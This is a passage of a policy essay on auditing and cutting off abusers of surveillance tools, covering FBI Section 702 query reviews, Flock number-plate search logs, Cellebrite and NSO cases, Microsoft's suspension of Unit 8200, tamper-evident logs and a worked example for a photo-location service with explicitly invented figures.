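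Requiring approval for batch searches also prevented many improper queries. From 2019 to 2021, batch searches produced tens of thousands of improper queries because one bad decision covered hundreds or thousands of names. After the FBI required a lawyer to approve every batch, reviewers found two batch queries that failed the legal standard.

Written reasons probably helped too, but only after the FBI fixed the requirement twice. The court doubted that picking a reason from a list amounted to a statement of facts, so in 2021 the FBI made staff write their own. Some then found ways to read the results without entering a reason, and in 2023 the FBI made them write it before the search would run. Writing a reason makes people think about the rule and gives reviewers something specific to check weeks later, when the user may have forgotten why they ran the search.

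The effect of penalties is harder to assess. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 cases of improper searching and found negligence in six. It suspended those six people's access and retrained them, and it referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The Inspector General thought the penalties had probably improved compliance but couldn't say by how much.

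### Searches that nobody ran

Several officials worried that the FBI had become too cautious. They told the Inspector General that staff avoided searching because of the forms, the repeated questions from auditors and the fear of punishment, which some called "FISA jail". Skipping a search could cause the FBI to miss an attack. Justice Department officials, citing anecdotal evidence, also told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff that some people may be reading through the data by hand instead of searching it.

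If the controls make investigators reluctant to search, some with good reasons may decide that a search isn't worth the trouble, and the log won't show it. The effect is the same as wrongly refusing a request. But the evidence for this reluctance is thin. Interviewees who run searches said that colleagues were reluctant, but none said they were reluctant themselves, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed the causes. One medium-sized field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those for foreigners. Staff there said the lawyers could manage the work and that agents liked having a record to protect them.

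The FBI's deputy director must approve the most sensitive searches, those for politicians and journalists, and some requests waited weeks or months. The FBI's rules let staff skip prior approval when a search could help remove a threat to life.

The FBI kept no record of sensitive requests that the deputy director refused. A former deputy director said he had declined several, but the FBI could not give the Inspector General examples or a total, so an outsider can't tell whether he stopped improper searches or useful ones. Searches in the sensitive categories rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI had not formally studied why, but suggested that operational needs had grown and staff had become more familiar with the rules. That may be right, but a compliance rate can't confirm it, because a search that the deputy director approves for a bad purpose can still have complete paperwork.

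### What a full audit missed

The review of every US-person query covered only the searches that the FBI had labelled as such. In 2021 the FBI mislabelled more than 60,000 searches, and over 90% of those were searches for Americans that lacked the label. The problem had shrunk by 2024, when reviewers found this error in 0.6% of the supposedly foreign searches they sampled. The mislabelled searches still escaped the extra checks until someone sampled them.

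A gap in the FBI's search logs came to light in August 2024. The bureau's main search system had a filter that let staff pick out anyone who had communicated with a target and read that person's messages. The Justice Department's lawyers, who have no access to the system and work from logs the FBI sends them, concluded that using the filter amounted to a new search. The system had never recorded these searches, so nobody could go back and check them. The lawyers thought most would have been proper. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 until its engineers had made it record each use.

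A provider could make the same mistake by logging the first question about a photograph but not the follow-up questions. If the first answer names a city and the user then asks about a shop sign in the photograph, the second answer may reveal where the person is.

The FBI also struggled to staff its audit office. At the time of the review, three employees and three contractors were doing the office's national-security work, and more than a dozen posts were vacant. A hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped it from filling them. In March the FBI told staff that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior post, and its head resigned the next month. The Inspector General recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers continue to review every US-person query, partly because they are independent of the FBI. But under the 2024 law, the duty to audit all of these queries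 was due to end by 20 April 2026.

Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026). Collection continues because the court approved another year of it in March. That approval ends in March 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that, unless Congress acts, surveillance would then need orders under an older part of the Act, which requires probable cause about each target.

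In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, describes disagreements over whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill and whether to require a warrant before anyone searches for Americans. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that some Democrats wanted to use the defence bill even though their party's incoming majority would probably reform the programme. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, named Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner as leading that effort.

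### Number-plate searches on the Flock network

American police have a much larger set of logs, and far fewer people read them. Flock's cameras photograph the number plates of passing cars, and forces can let one another search their cameras. An officer enters a plate and a reason, and the system records the search in the logs of the agencies whose cameras it covered. No judge or lawyer has to approve the search first.

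EFF, the digital-rights group, used public-records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies. About 20% of the searches, some 2.4 million, had only a vague reason listed, such as "investigation", so a reviewer couldn't assess them from the log. Officers had also marked hundreds of searches with "protest" or similar words, in some cases without naming any crime. Some of those could have concerned real offences, such as an assault at a march, but a force would have to open the case file to find out.

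In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,345 cameras across the country for a woman and gave as the reason that she had had an abortion. 404 Media found the search in police logs. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety and that his officers were trying to help her. EFF later obtained records showing that the office had opened a "death investigation" over the fetus and had discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her. The search reached cameras in states where abortion is legal. Police in those states had their own records of the search, so outsiders didn't have to rely on Texas to release one.

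The log was revealing because the officer had written the reason honestly, presumably because he saw nothing wrong with it. Flock has since introduced a filter to block searches in certain states if the reason mentions a purpose that state law forbids, such as abortion or immigration enforcement, and has moved towards having officers choose an offence from a list. The filter will stop officers who don't know the law, but others can get around it by typing a different reason. A list makes reasons easier to count, but the FBI tried one in 2019 and had to replace it. A list of offences would also have hidden the slurs or stereotypes about Romani people that EFF found in searches by officers at more than 80 agencies.

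Officers also misuse the cameras for private ends. The Institute for Justice, an American civil-liberties law firm that campaigns against mass use of number-plate readers, has built a database of more than 100 abuses. In one case, the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new partner's 64 times over about four months in 2023. As chief, he was the person who should have noticed such a pattern. The database can't show how common such abuse is, because it contains only discovered cases.

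Audits are now disputed themselves, as in Little Rock, Arkansas, in November 2026. Before relying on any police audit, a city council should ask how many searches the auditors read, whether they compared the reasons given for them with case files, and whether the auditors work for the police chief.

### Who found each abuse

| Abuse | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|
| FBI searches for protesters and campaign donors | Justice Department lawyers | Reviewing the FBI's records |
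| FBI searches through the unlogged filter | Justice Department lawyers | Learning how the FBI's search system worked |
| Police searches marked "protest" | EFF | Requesting logs under public-records laws |
| The Texas abortion search | 404 Media | Reading logs from the shared network |
| Pegasus attacks on journalists and activists | Mainly Citizen Lab and Amnesty International | Examining the victims' phones |

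The searcher's own supervisor did not raise the alarm in any of these cases. Three FBI field offices did report four improper searches themselves in the year after the 2024 law, but three of those were typing errors and the fourth lacked a lawyer's approval. People are much more likely to report their own slips than a search that would embarrass the office.

Public access to logs made the Flock discoveries possible, but when published logs include plate numbers, a suspect can learn that the police are looking for his car, and a stalker can learn where a woman's car has attracted attention. Publishing the agency, the date, the type of crime and the number of cameras, while keeping plates and names for official reviewers, would preserve much of the benefit. The Texas search would still have been exposed if the officer's typed reason had also been published.

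### When the customer holds the log

The people who found the Pegasus abuses had to examine phones because they had no logs to read. NSO says it can't see whom its customers target, so its contracts require customers to hand over records when it investigates a complaint. NSO therefore depends on the agency under suspicion to provide the evidence.

A customer can refuse to hand over its logs, and NSO can then suspend it. Suspension is a real penalty, but NSO has to decide, without knowing what happened, whether to give up the revenue. An agency that did target a journalist may prefer suspension to handing over the proof. Paragon says Italy similarly declined its help in the case of Fanpage's editor and lost access to Graphite, Paragon's spyware.

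Another weakness is that NSO asks for a log only after it hears an allegation, and most of its allegations in 2020 came from outsiders. If the target never discovers the spyware, nobody complains or asks for the log. Even a complete and accurate log will therefore reveal little abuse if it is used only to confirm what a victim has already proved.

The provider of a hosted tool can log each search as it runs, so the customer can't edit the record or refuse to hand it over. The provider can also look for patterns before anyone complains. But it loses a customer each time it finds serious abuse, and it may want to hide its own failure to act. Someone outside both organisations should therefore be able to tell if the provider has altered the log.

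### Logs that nobody can quietly change

A tamper-evident log makes alterations detectable. It uses hashes, the short codes that change if anyone alters a file.

1. A user searches, and the software writes an entry.
2. The software combines the entry with the code from the previous entry and computes a new code. In symbols, cₙ = H(entryₙ, cₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function.
3. At fixed times, the provider sends the latest code to outsiders, such as a court, a regulator and a university. The code tells them nothing useful about the searches.
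4. An auditor who later receives the full log recomputes every code from the start and compares the last one with the code the outsiders hold.

If the provider deletes entry 500 out of 1,000, every code from that point on changes, and the last one no longer matches the copy that outsiders hold. The provider could still show one version of the log to the court and another to the university, so the outsiders also have to compare codes with each other.

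An auditor can check one entry without reading the whole log. If the software arranges the codes in a tree, in which each code combines the two below it, about 20 codes can prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries. Web browsers rely on public logs built this way to expose fraudulent website certificates.

Tamper-evident logging proves that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but not that the software recorded every search. It would have preserved the FBI's records and still left out the filter searches. To prevent such omissions, the provider can have an outside computer sign a receipt for each new entry and design the tool to release the street address only after it has the receipt. This works on a hosted tool, but an agency with good engineers could alter a shipped tool so that it no longer requires the receipt.

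### Letting outsiders check secret searches

Some logs have to stay secret while a case is open, but the public can still check certain facts about them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), by the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues, describes a system that allows this for court-ordered surveillance. A location tool could use a similar design.

1. A judge approves an order and publishes a commitment to it. This is a code computed from the order and a long random number, so nobody can guess the order from the code, and the judge can't swap in a different order later.
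2. The judge also publishes a date for reconsidering whether the order should stay secret. If the date passes and nothing happens, anyone can see that it is overdue.
3. The agency sends the order to the provider, which checks it against the published code.
4. The provider runs the search and publishes a commitment to what it did.
5. The provider publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The statement might be that the search concerned the picture named in the order and took place before the order expired.

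Outsiders could then confirm that every search the provider published had a matching order, without learning whom the police were looking for. They could also count the searches. If even the number from each court is sensitive, courts can split their figures into random parts and publish only a joint total. For example, three courts that approved 4, 7 and 2 searches would publish only the total of 13.

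| | Part sent to court A | Part sent to court B | Part sent to court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court A splits 4 | 10 | −9 | 3 |
| Court B splits 7 | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| Court C splits 2 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Sum that each court publishes | 14 | −3 | 2 |

The published sums add up to 13, the correct total. No court sees enough parts to work out another court's number, unless two of them combine what they know. A real system would use much larger random numbers, so that a single part reveals nothing about a court's number.

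These methods help when people trust the judges but not the record-keeping. If the spyware used in Catalonia had been built to require a published order, these methods would have shown that most of its targets had none. They do much less to expose a lie in the original application for an order. A proof that a search matched its order is equally valid whether the order targeted a kidnapper or a critic, so if a state's courts approve both, its public record will show no violations.

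### The chance of catching a dishonest user

Suppose an official makes *k* improper searches. Reviewers read a share *f* of all searches, chosen at random, and recognise an improper one with probability *d* when they read it. The chance that they catch any one of his searches is *fd*, and the chance that they miss it is 1 − *fd*. If the searches are independent, they miss all *k* with probability (1 − *fd*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

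1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ

| Review | 1 improper search | 20 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 1%, recognise half | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Read 10%, recognise half | 5% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Read all, recognise one in ten | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Read all, but the reader is the persecutor | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random review is much more likely to catch an official who makes many improper searches than one who makes only one. If reviewers read every entry but recognise only one improper search in ten, a stalker who needs a single address has a 90% chance of going undetected. When a single answer from a tool is enough to cause harm, the log mainly deters misuse and helps to establish afterwards what happened.

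The formula overestimates the chance of catching an official who types the same convincing lie every time, because a reviewer who believes it once will probably believe it again. In the extreme case, where one reviewer in ten would always recognize the lie and the others never would, a single reviewer reading all 20 searches has a 10% chance of catching him, not the 88% the formula gives. Giving the searches to different reviewers raises that chance.

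Repeated searches for the same target can be a sign of misuse. Any one of the Sedgwick chief's searches could have looked routine, but 164 searches for one car in four months do not. Simple software that groups searches by target would have put his at the top of the list. A provider should therefore review patterns as well as random samples, and send the list to someone other than the police chief.

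The value of *d* also depends on the kind of misuse. A reviewer can spot a typing error by comparing the search with the approval form, so *d* is close to 1. To spot a false reason that refers to a real case, she would have to open the case file or telephone a witness. This may partly explain why the FBI's reviewers found mostly slips. The 98.9% compliance rate is good evidence that staff follow the procedure, but weaker evidence that nobody is lying about the reason for a search.

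A provider can measure *d* by planting invented improper searches in the log, some careless and some with a good cover story, and counting how many the reviewers report. If they report nine of ten careless ones and none of the others, the audit probably catches most careless misuse but little that has a good cover story.

Raising *f* is mostly a matter of money. At 15 minutes each, the 9,089 FBI searches would take about 2,270 hours to review, a little more than a year's work for one person. Reviewing the 2,964,643 terms of 2021 would have taken about 370 people working for a year, and the 12 million Flock searches would take 1,500. The FBI could have all of its US-person queries audited because opt-in and prior approval had already removed most of them. A location tool should likewise first keep street-level searches few enough for people to read them all, then use software to check the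 rest for patterns.

Spending more on log review doesn't help when the persecutor does the reviewing. The reviewers may read every entry carefully, but they consider a search for an exiled journalist legitimate, so *d* is zero. Only a reader with different loyalties can raise *d*, such as the provider, a foreign regulator or a court that the government doesn't control.

The target of a search is often the person best able to tell whether it was improper. The Sedgwick chief's former girlfriend would have recognised those searches as improper within seconds, and an exile would understand at once why her old government had looked up her street. A provider could require agencies to notify people once a case closes, as American wiretap law generally does. A persecuting institution would never close the case, so the provider would need to set a date after which it sends the notice itself unless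 an independent court objects. The provider often won't know who is in the picture or how to reach them, and a warning that arrives a year late may come too late to prevent harm.

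## Cutting off a user after abuse

An auditor who finds an improper search can't prevent the next one unless somebody takes the tool away. For that to work, somebody has to notice the abuse and decide that it justifies a cut-off, the tool has to stop working, and somebody has to tell the people harmed. Cellebrite, the Israeli phone-extraction company, has had trouble at every step.

Cellebrite's main product, UFED, connects to a phone by cable, copies what is on it and can often get past the lock. Customers use the company's products in nearly 3 million investigations a year, according to *Response Requested*, a letter by its chief marketing officer (Gee, 2026).

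### Russia after the sales stopped

On 18 March 2021 Cellebrite (2021) announced that it would immediately stop selling to Russia and Belarus. An Israeli lawyer, Eitay Mack, had petitioned a Tel Aviv court the previous September over the company's sales to Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes many of the government's opponents. Mack and the newspaper Haaretz had revealed that the Committee used Cellebrite's tools more than 26,000 times, according to Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026).

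On 31 May 2021, security officers took Andrey Pivovarov off a plane in Saint Petersburg. He had led the opposition group Open Russia and dissolved it four days earlier to protect its staff from prosecution. Investigators confiscated his iPhone 12 and MacBook, and he gave nobody his passwords.

In June 2026 Citizen Lab published two kinds of evidence that Russian officials had used UFED on Pivovarov's iPhone. The phone's record of computers that had connected to it included an entry from 17 June 2021, with an identifying code that also appears in software signed by Cellebrite. The interior ministry's forensic report, which the authorities gave him during his prosecution, names two Cellebrite products, UFED 4PC and Physical Analyzer. It describes how examiners took data from WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber and searched it for his organisation and his partner. The examiners also admitted that encryption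 had kept them out of the MacBook. Because the phone's record and the ministry's report both point to Cellebrite's tools, the finding is very hard to dispute.

A court sentenced Pivovarov to four years in prison in July 2022, and he was freed in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. The examiners had also searched his data for Anastasiya Burakova, a lawyer at Open Russia. Hackers linked to Russia's security service later sent her a malicious attachment, which she did not open. Citizen Lab thinks the data from Pivovarov's phone may have helped the hackers, but it has not established a link.

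UFED kept working because it runs on the customer's own equipment. Older versions have an offline mode, and many functions don't need updates. Cellebrite says it has been able to stop an internet-connected UFED when its licence expires since March 2021, but this doesn't cover devices that officers keep offline. Cellebrite (2022) said it had immediately "shut down and blacklisted" all its Russian licences in March 2021. If so, the shutdown did not reach the machine that copied Pivovarov's phone 91 days after the announcement.

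Gee replied that any use in Russia after March 2021 was unauthorised, and that equipment sold before then would not work on modern phones. He is probably right about the newest phones, since phone makers keep changing their locks. But Pivovarov's iPhone was a recent model when the police copied it, and Access Now cites official documents that suggest the Committee still used UFED in 2022. A 2024 investigation by First Department, a Russian human-rights group, suggests that officials may have obtained software updates years after the company left. The updates may have come through resellers, which reportedly supplied Hong Kong's authorities with products and updates after Cellebrite officially ended their access.

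Gee also asked why Citizen Lab, which is in Canada, had not investigated Magnet Forensics, a Canadian competitor. The answer would not change what the Russian ministry wrote, though it is reasonable to ask how researchers choose their targets.

A photo-location tool shipped to a police force would go out of date much more slowly than UFED, Cellebrite's phone-extraction tool, because streets change less often than phone locks. A provider that waited for the tool to become outdated, rather than cutting off a customer's access, could wait many years.

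### Serbia, Jordan and Kenya

In February 2024, Serbian police brought the journalist Slaviša Milanov to a station after a seemingly routine traffic stop and asked him to leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, its data and wi-fi were off. He contacted Amnesty International, whose analysts found traces of a Cellebrite product on the phone, according to its report *A Digital Prison* (2024). The authorities had used this kind of access to install spyware on some phones.

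Cellebrite (2024) promised on 16 December to investigate. On 25 February 2025, 71 days later, it said it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, without naming them. During that time, on 25 December, the police held a student activist, and Amnesty later found that somebody had used Cellebrite's tool on his phone too, according to SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025).

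Cellebrite has taken no comparable step in Jordan. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* presents seven cases, based on four phones and three court files, from late 2023 to mid-2025, a period of protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza. A court fined one human-rights defender 5,000 dinars (about $7,000) for posts on X that criticised Arab governments' policies towards Israel. In another case, the police needed to know only whether a phone was logged in to a particular Facebook account, but they extracted all the data they could. Cellebrite's public relations firm said the company did not comment on specifics.

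Kenyan police arrested Boniface Mwangi, an activist who plans to run for president in 2027, at his home on 19 July 2025. They returned his Samsung phone in September with its password protection removed. Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* (2026) reports traces of Cellebrite's software on the phone from 20 and 21 July, when the police had it. A Cellebrite spokesman told CyberScoop (*Citizen Lab links Cellebrite to the hacking*) that the company investigates "credible, substantiated evidence" and does not respond to speculation.

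| Country | Who exposed the abuse | Cellebrite's response | Did the tool stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Mack and Haaretz | Ended sales in March 2021 | No, officials used it three months later |
| Serbia | Milanov and Amnesty | Suspended some customers after 71 days | Yes, according to Cellebrite |
| Jordan | Citizen Lab | Declined to discuss the cases | No sign of a cut-off |
| Kenya | Mwangi and Citizen Lab | Dismissed "speculation" | No sign of a cut-off |

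Cellebrite acted only in Serbia, although the evidence from Jordan and Kenya was of similar quality. In all three countries, researchers examined phones that the police had held and found traces of the company's software. Cellebrite may have checked further in private, but it has published nothing to show that it did so for Jordan or Kenya. The company says it has stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020, but it has not said how it decides which customers to cut off.

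### "A warrant or appropriate equivalent"

Cellebrite's due process standard may partly explain why it suspended customers in Serbia but kept those in Jordan and Kenya. Its *Our Commitment to Corporate Responsibility* says customers use its products with due process, meaning "a warrant or appropriate equivalent depending on the jurisdiction". Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that Serbian police and intelligence officers used the tool outside legally sanctioned processes. In Jordan, the authorities invoked the country's Cybercrime Law in five of the seven cases, and in Kenya, the police had a search warrant.

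Pivovarov's case would have met the standard if Russia had still been a customer, because investigators had opened a criminal case under a published law and formally ordered the examination of his devices. This is why Citizen Lab wants vendors to judge a state's choice of cases as well as its procedures. Cellebrite's rule on journalists and activists has the same gap. Cellebrite does not condone the use of its products against them, but says that such use breaks the licence when it falls "outside the bounds of a legally sanctioned investigation". A government can therefore comply by opening an investigation into the journalist whose phone it wants to search.

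Customers must also certify that they have legal authority before they use the technology, a spokesman told CyberScoop for *Researchers find Jordan government used Cellebrite phone-cracking tech against activists*. Such a certification can be true and still hide abuse. For example, Citizen Lab cites a Privacy International investigation that found Kenya's intelligence service tapped phones without warrants and then tipped off detectives, who repeated the surveillance with warrants.

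A decision to cut off a user starts with an allegation about a handful of cases, so Cellebrite would not have to assess 3 million investigations a year, which it could never do. The charge sheet is often public, and a reviewer can see within an hour that, for example, a man is on trial for posts about foreign policy. Cellebrite already lists use "not in accordance with international law" among its grounds for action, so it could suspend a unit that brings such prosecutions without a new policy. A provider of a location tool could go further and state in its contract that any search relating to certain offences, such as "fake news", insulting officials or belonging to a banned political group, leads to suspension.

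### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a better way to stop a customer because it held the customer's data in its own data centres. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets.

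Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but the company hadn't known, or hadn't established, that this customer was doing it. In May 2025 it had said a review found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, while conceding that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's article, it hired an outside law firm to look again. The reviewers read Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, emails and internal messages, but not the stored files, which Microsoft promises customers it won't open. The records supported parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands.

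On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled specific subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

The cut-off came seven weeks after the first article. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. An Israeli official said the cut-off had not damaged the military's capabilities. Microsoft kept selling cybersecurity and other services to Israel, and the employees who had campaigned against its military contracts pointed out that most of those contracts were unaffected. In December 2025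 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data-protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over the recordings.

A provider of a location tool can see more than Microsoft could. Microsoft rented out storage and had promised not to look inside, but a location service has to process each photograph to answer a search. Its contract has to reserve the right to read the log of those searches, or the provider will end up in Microsoft's position. Once a serious allegation arrives, the provider should, unlike Microsoft, save its records and block bulk exports before it tells the customer anything, because a customer that learns of the investigation first has time to leave with the data.

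### Tools that a provider can recall

A provider whose tool runs on the customer's own machines can still keep some control by making the software stop working unless the provider keeps renewing it. The provider sends a short message, such as "this unit may search until Friday", with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The software checks the signature and the date each time it starts, and won't run if the date has passed. To cut off a customer, the provider stops sending these messages, which works even if the customer has taken the machine offline.

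If Cellebrite's Russian devices had needed a new key every 30 days, even a key issued on the day of the announcement would have expired on 17 April 2021, two months before anyone connected Pivovarov's phone to a device. Cellebrite says it is moving all its licences to annual subscriptions, and that devices will stop working when these expire. That is an improvement, but a customer that abuses the tool at a random point in the year would still have six months of access left on average.

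| Arrangement | Longest use after the provider's decision | What a determined customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted tool | Minutes | Keep earlier answers and go to a rival |
| Shipped tool with a daily key | A day | Alter the software to skip the check |
| Shipped tool with an annual licence | A year | The same, or set the clock back |
| Shipped tool with no expiry | Until it is obsolete | Carry on as before |
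| Downloadable model weights | No limit | Carry on, and pass copies to others |

Engineers at a security service could remove a date check from software they hold, so the provider should also keep control of something the tool needs. If the tool compares a picture with a library of street images, the provider could keep that library on its own computers. Paragon's spyware depends on regular updates, which gives the company similar control.

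A developer can't cut off an abusive user of a general AI model whose weights anyone can download, because the knowledge that lets the model recognise a type of kerb or roof tile is in the weights. A licence can forbid persecution, but the developer can't enforce it on other people's computers, and banning an account does nothing to copies already downloaded. The developer therefore decides on access only once, for all future users, when it publishes the weights. This is a strong reason to withhold them only if the model is much better at street-level location than the models already available.

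### Losing the tool in the middle of a case

Honest agencies have good reason to dislike tools that a foreign company can switch off. A detective searching for a missing child could lose her account because an officer in another unit used the tool to follow his former wife. A company may also cut off access for reasons unrelated to abuse. Cellebrite's licence terms, as reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Invocation of Disabling Code Clause in Contracts*, allow the company to disable its software without the customer's consent if it reasonably believes the use is illegal or if an invoice is more than 60 days overdue.

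The company's own government can also interfere. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. Khan's office was investigating war crimes, including by Israeli leaders, so he was a legitimate investigator with reason to fear a cut-off. The US Department of Defense made a similar complaint about Anthropic, warning that a supplier might disable its model during operations.

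These harms are serious, but a provider can reduce them without giving up the power to cut off access. It can suspend one login if one officer is under suspicion, a unit if the supervisor approved the searches, and a whole agency only if the abuse was the agency's policy. Results from earlier searches can stay available so that a trial doesn't collapse. During a suspension, the provider's staff can run urgent searches for missing children after checking each request. The contract can list every ground for a cut-off and exclude late payment while a case is open.

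Deciding when to cut off access is harder. In Serbia, Cellebrite apparently let its customers keep the tool during its 71-day investigation, and police used it on another activist nine days in. An immediate freeze might have prevented that, but if the allegation had been false, honest officers would have lost the tool for ten weeks. A freeze would be easier to justify if it had a short deadline, say two weeks, after which the provider must either show its evidence to an outside reviewer or restore access. The deadline would protect honest agencies and keep the provider from avoiding a decision by investigating indefinitely.

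Legitimate agencies can protect themselves against being cut off by keeping a second supplier, but so can persecutors, as Unit 8200's reported plan to move to Amazon suggests. Suppliers could share the names of customers they have cut off, but an honest force that was falsely accused would then lose every tool at once, so suppliers should share the evidence too.

### Telling the people harmed

Most of Cellebrite's victims learned that their phones had been searched because the police were careless or recorded it in their paperwork. Milanov noticed that his phone's settings had changed, and Mwangi's phone opened without a password. A Jordanian student who had refused to give up the passcode found it written on tape stuck to the back of the phone. Pivovarov read about UFED in the case against him. Mwangi told CyberScoop that he felt violated because his phone held family photographs and private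 conversations. He said it was as if "someone was in your private thoughts".

The traces identified the product but not the customer, since the code on Pivovarov's iPhone is the same one that Citizen Lab found on phones in Jordan. Citizen Lab wants Cellebrite's tool to leave a watermark unique to the customer on each phone it copies, so that a victim can show which agency was responsible and the company can't claim it didn't know. Citizen Lab says the company has answered its questions vaguely. In The Record's *Russia used Cellebrite phone-hacking tool to crack down on dissident*, Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton adds that the watermark should have a cryptographic signature, which would make it hard to fake a mark and frame an agency.

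A location tool needs only a copy of a picture, so it leaves nothing on the victim's phone for them to notice or for a laboratory to find. The provider may be the only party outside the agency that knows the tool was used, which gives it a stronger duty to tell victims than Cellebrite has. If the provider doesn't know who is in the picture, it may still know where the picture came from, and the platform that hosted it can pass a warning to the account that posted it.

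Few victims get more than the knowledge that they were targeted. In Greece, it took the journalist Thanasis Koukakis almost five years to obtain a ruling on the use of Predator spyware against him. On 26 February 2026, a court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold Predator, of illegally accessing computer systems and breaching data protection and the secrecy of communications. The four, who include Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, face up to eight years in prison, but the court suspended their sentences pending appeal. The ruling covered only the sellers of the spyware. Rijtano describes it as the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe.

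In June 2023 the European Parliament recommended that governments notify people they had placed under surveillance. It also called for a fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine their phones for free. A member of the inquiry behind the recommendations told Rijtano that neither the European Commission nor the member states had acted on them. Rebecca White of Amnesty International calls the result "double victimization", because people suffer the intrusion and then are repeatedly blocked when they seek redress.

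Companies could do some of this without waiting for governments. Access Now wants makers of phone-extraction tools to pay into victim funds and to make their tools detectable, so that victims can challenge the evidence in court. A provider could finance such a fund by requiring a deposit from each agency, which the agency would lose if abuse were proven. The deposit would have to be small enough for an honest police force in a poor country to afford, so it would do more to compensate victims than to deter a rich security service.

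If a hostile security service learns what street a person lives on, she may need to move that night, long before the provider decides whether to close the service's account. The provider should therefore warn her as soon as it has good reason to suspect that the search was abusive, and tell her exactly what the tool returned. Some warnings will go to people an honest detective was right to look for, and a fugitive may escape as a result. To limit that risk, the provider can first ask a reviewer outside both the agency and the company to look at the case, if one can answer within hours.

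## A worked example: combining the controls on a photo-location service

A provider would normally use several of these controls together, and their combined effect is hard to predict from what each does alone. Suppose a company runs a hosted service that can identify the street where a photograph was taken. Anyone can ask which country a photograph shows, but users must apply for street-level answers. Raven, a real police tool formerly called GeoSpy, already goes further and can match a picture of a room to a particular home. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reported that Raven clearly draws on sites such as Zillow and Airbnb.

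Every number in the example is made up to show how the controls interact. None of them estimates how a real scheme performs.

### Ten thousand applicants

In one year 10,000 people apply, each with one case. The wrong users (impostors, rogue officials and officials of persecuting institutions) make up 5% of applicants. The provider checks each person's identity, then vets the agency and state behind them, and finally requires a warrant that the issuing court confirms.

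| Group | Applicants | Pass identity checks | Pass agency vetting | Pass the warrant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials on proper cases | 9,000 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Journalists and human-rights researchers | 500 | 40% | 95% | 0% |
| Impostors | 100 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Rogue officials | 100 | 98% | 95% | 5% |
| Officials of persecuting institutions | 300 | 98% | 20% | 95% |

The pass rates match the pattern in real cases. Identity checks can't screen out people with genuine badges, and the few impostors who get through have taken over a real official's account. Many journalists fail the checks because they have no employer to vouch for them.

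Agency vetting turns away some honest police along with most persecuting institutions. The warrant rule stops every reporter and most rogue officials, but a persecuting institution usually gets a court order, as Polish agencies did when they used Pegasus.

Each check applies only to the people who passed the one before. For example, 294 persecuting officials pass the identity checks, and 20% of those, about 59, pass agency vetting.

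| Group | Applied | After identity checks | After agency vetting | After the warrant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials on proper cases | 9,000 | 8,820 | 8,379 | 7,541 |
| Journalists and human-rights researchers | 500 | 200 | 190 | 0 |
| Impostors | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Rogue officials | 100 | 98 | 93 | 5 |
| Officials of persecuting institutions | 300 | 294 | 59 | 56 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,417 | 8,726 | 7,602 |
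| Wrong users' share | 5% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The share of wrong users falls from 5% to 0.8%, and about 92% of those who remain serve persecuting institutions. The scheme also shuts out every journalist and 16% of the officials with proper cases. If the provider skipped agency vetting and kept the other two checks, 279 persecuting officials would get in instead of 56, and wrong users would make up 3.5% of the total.

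The three checks differ a great deal in what they cost honest people.

| Check | Wrong users stopped | Honest applicants refused | Honest refusals per wrong user stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
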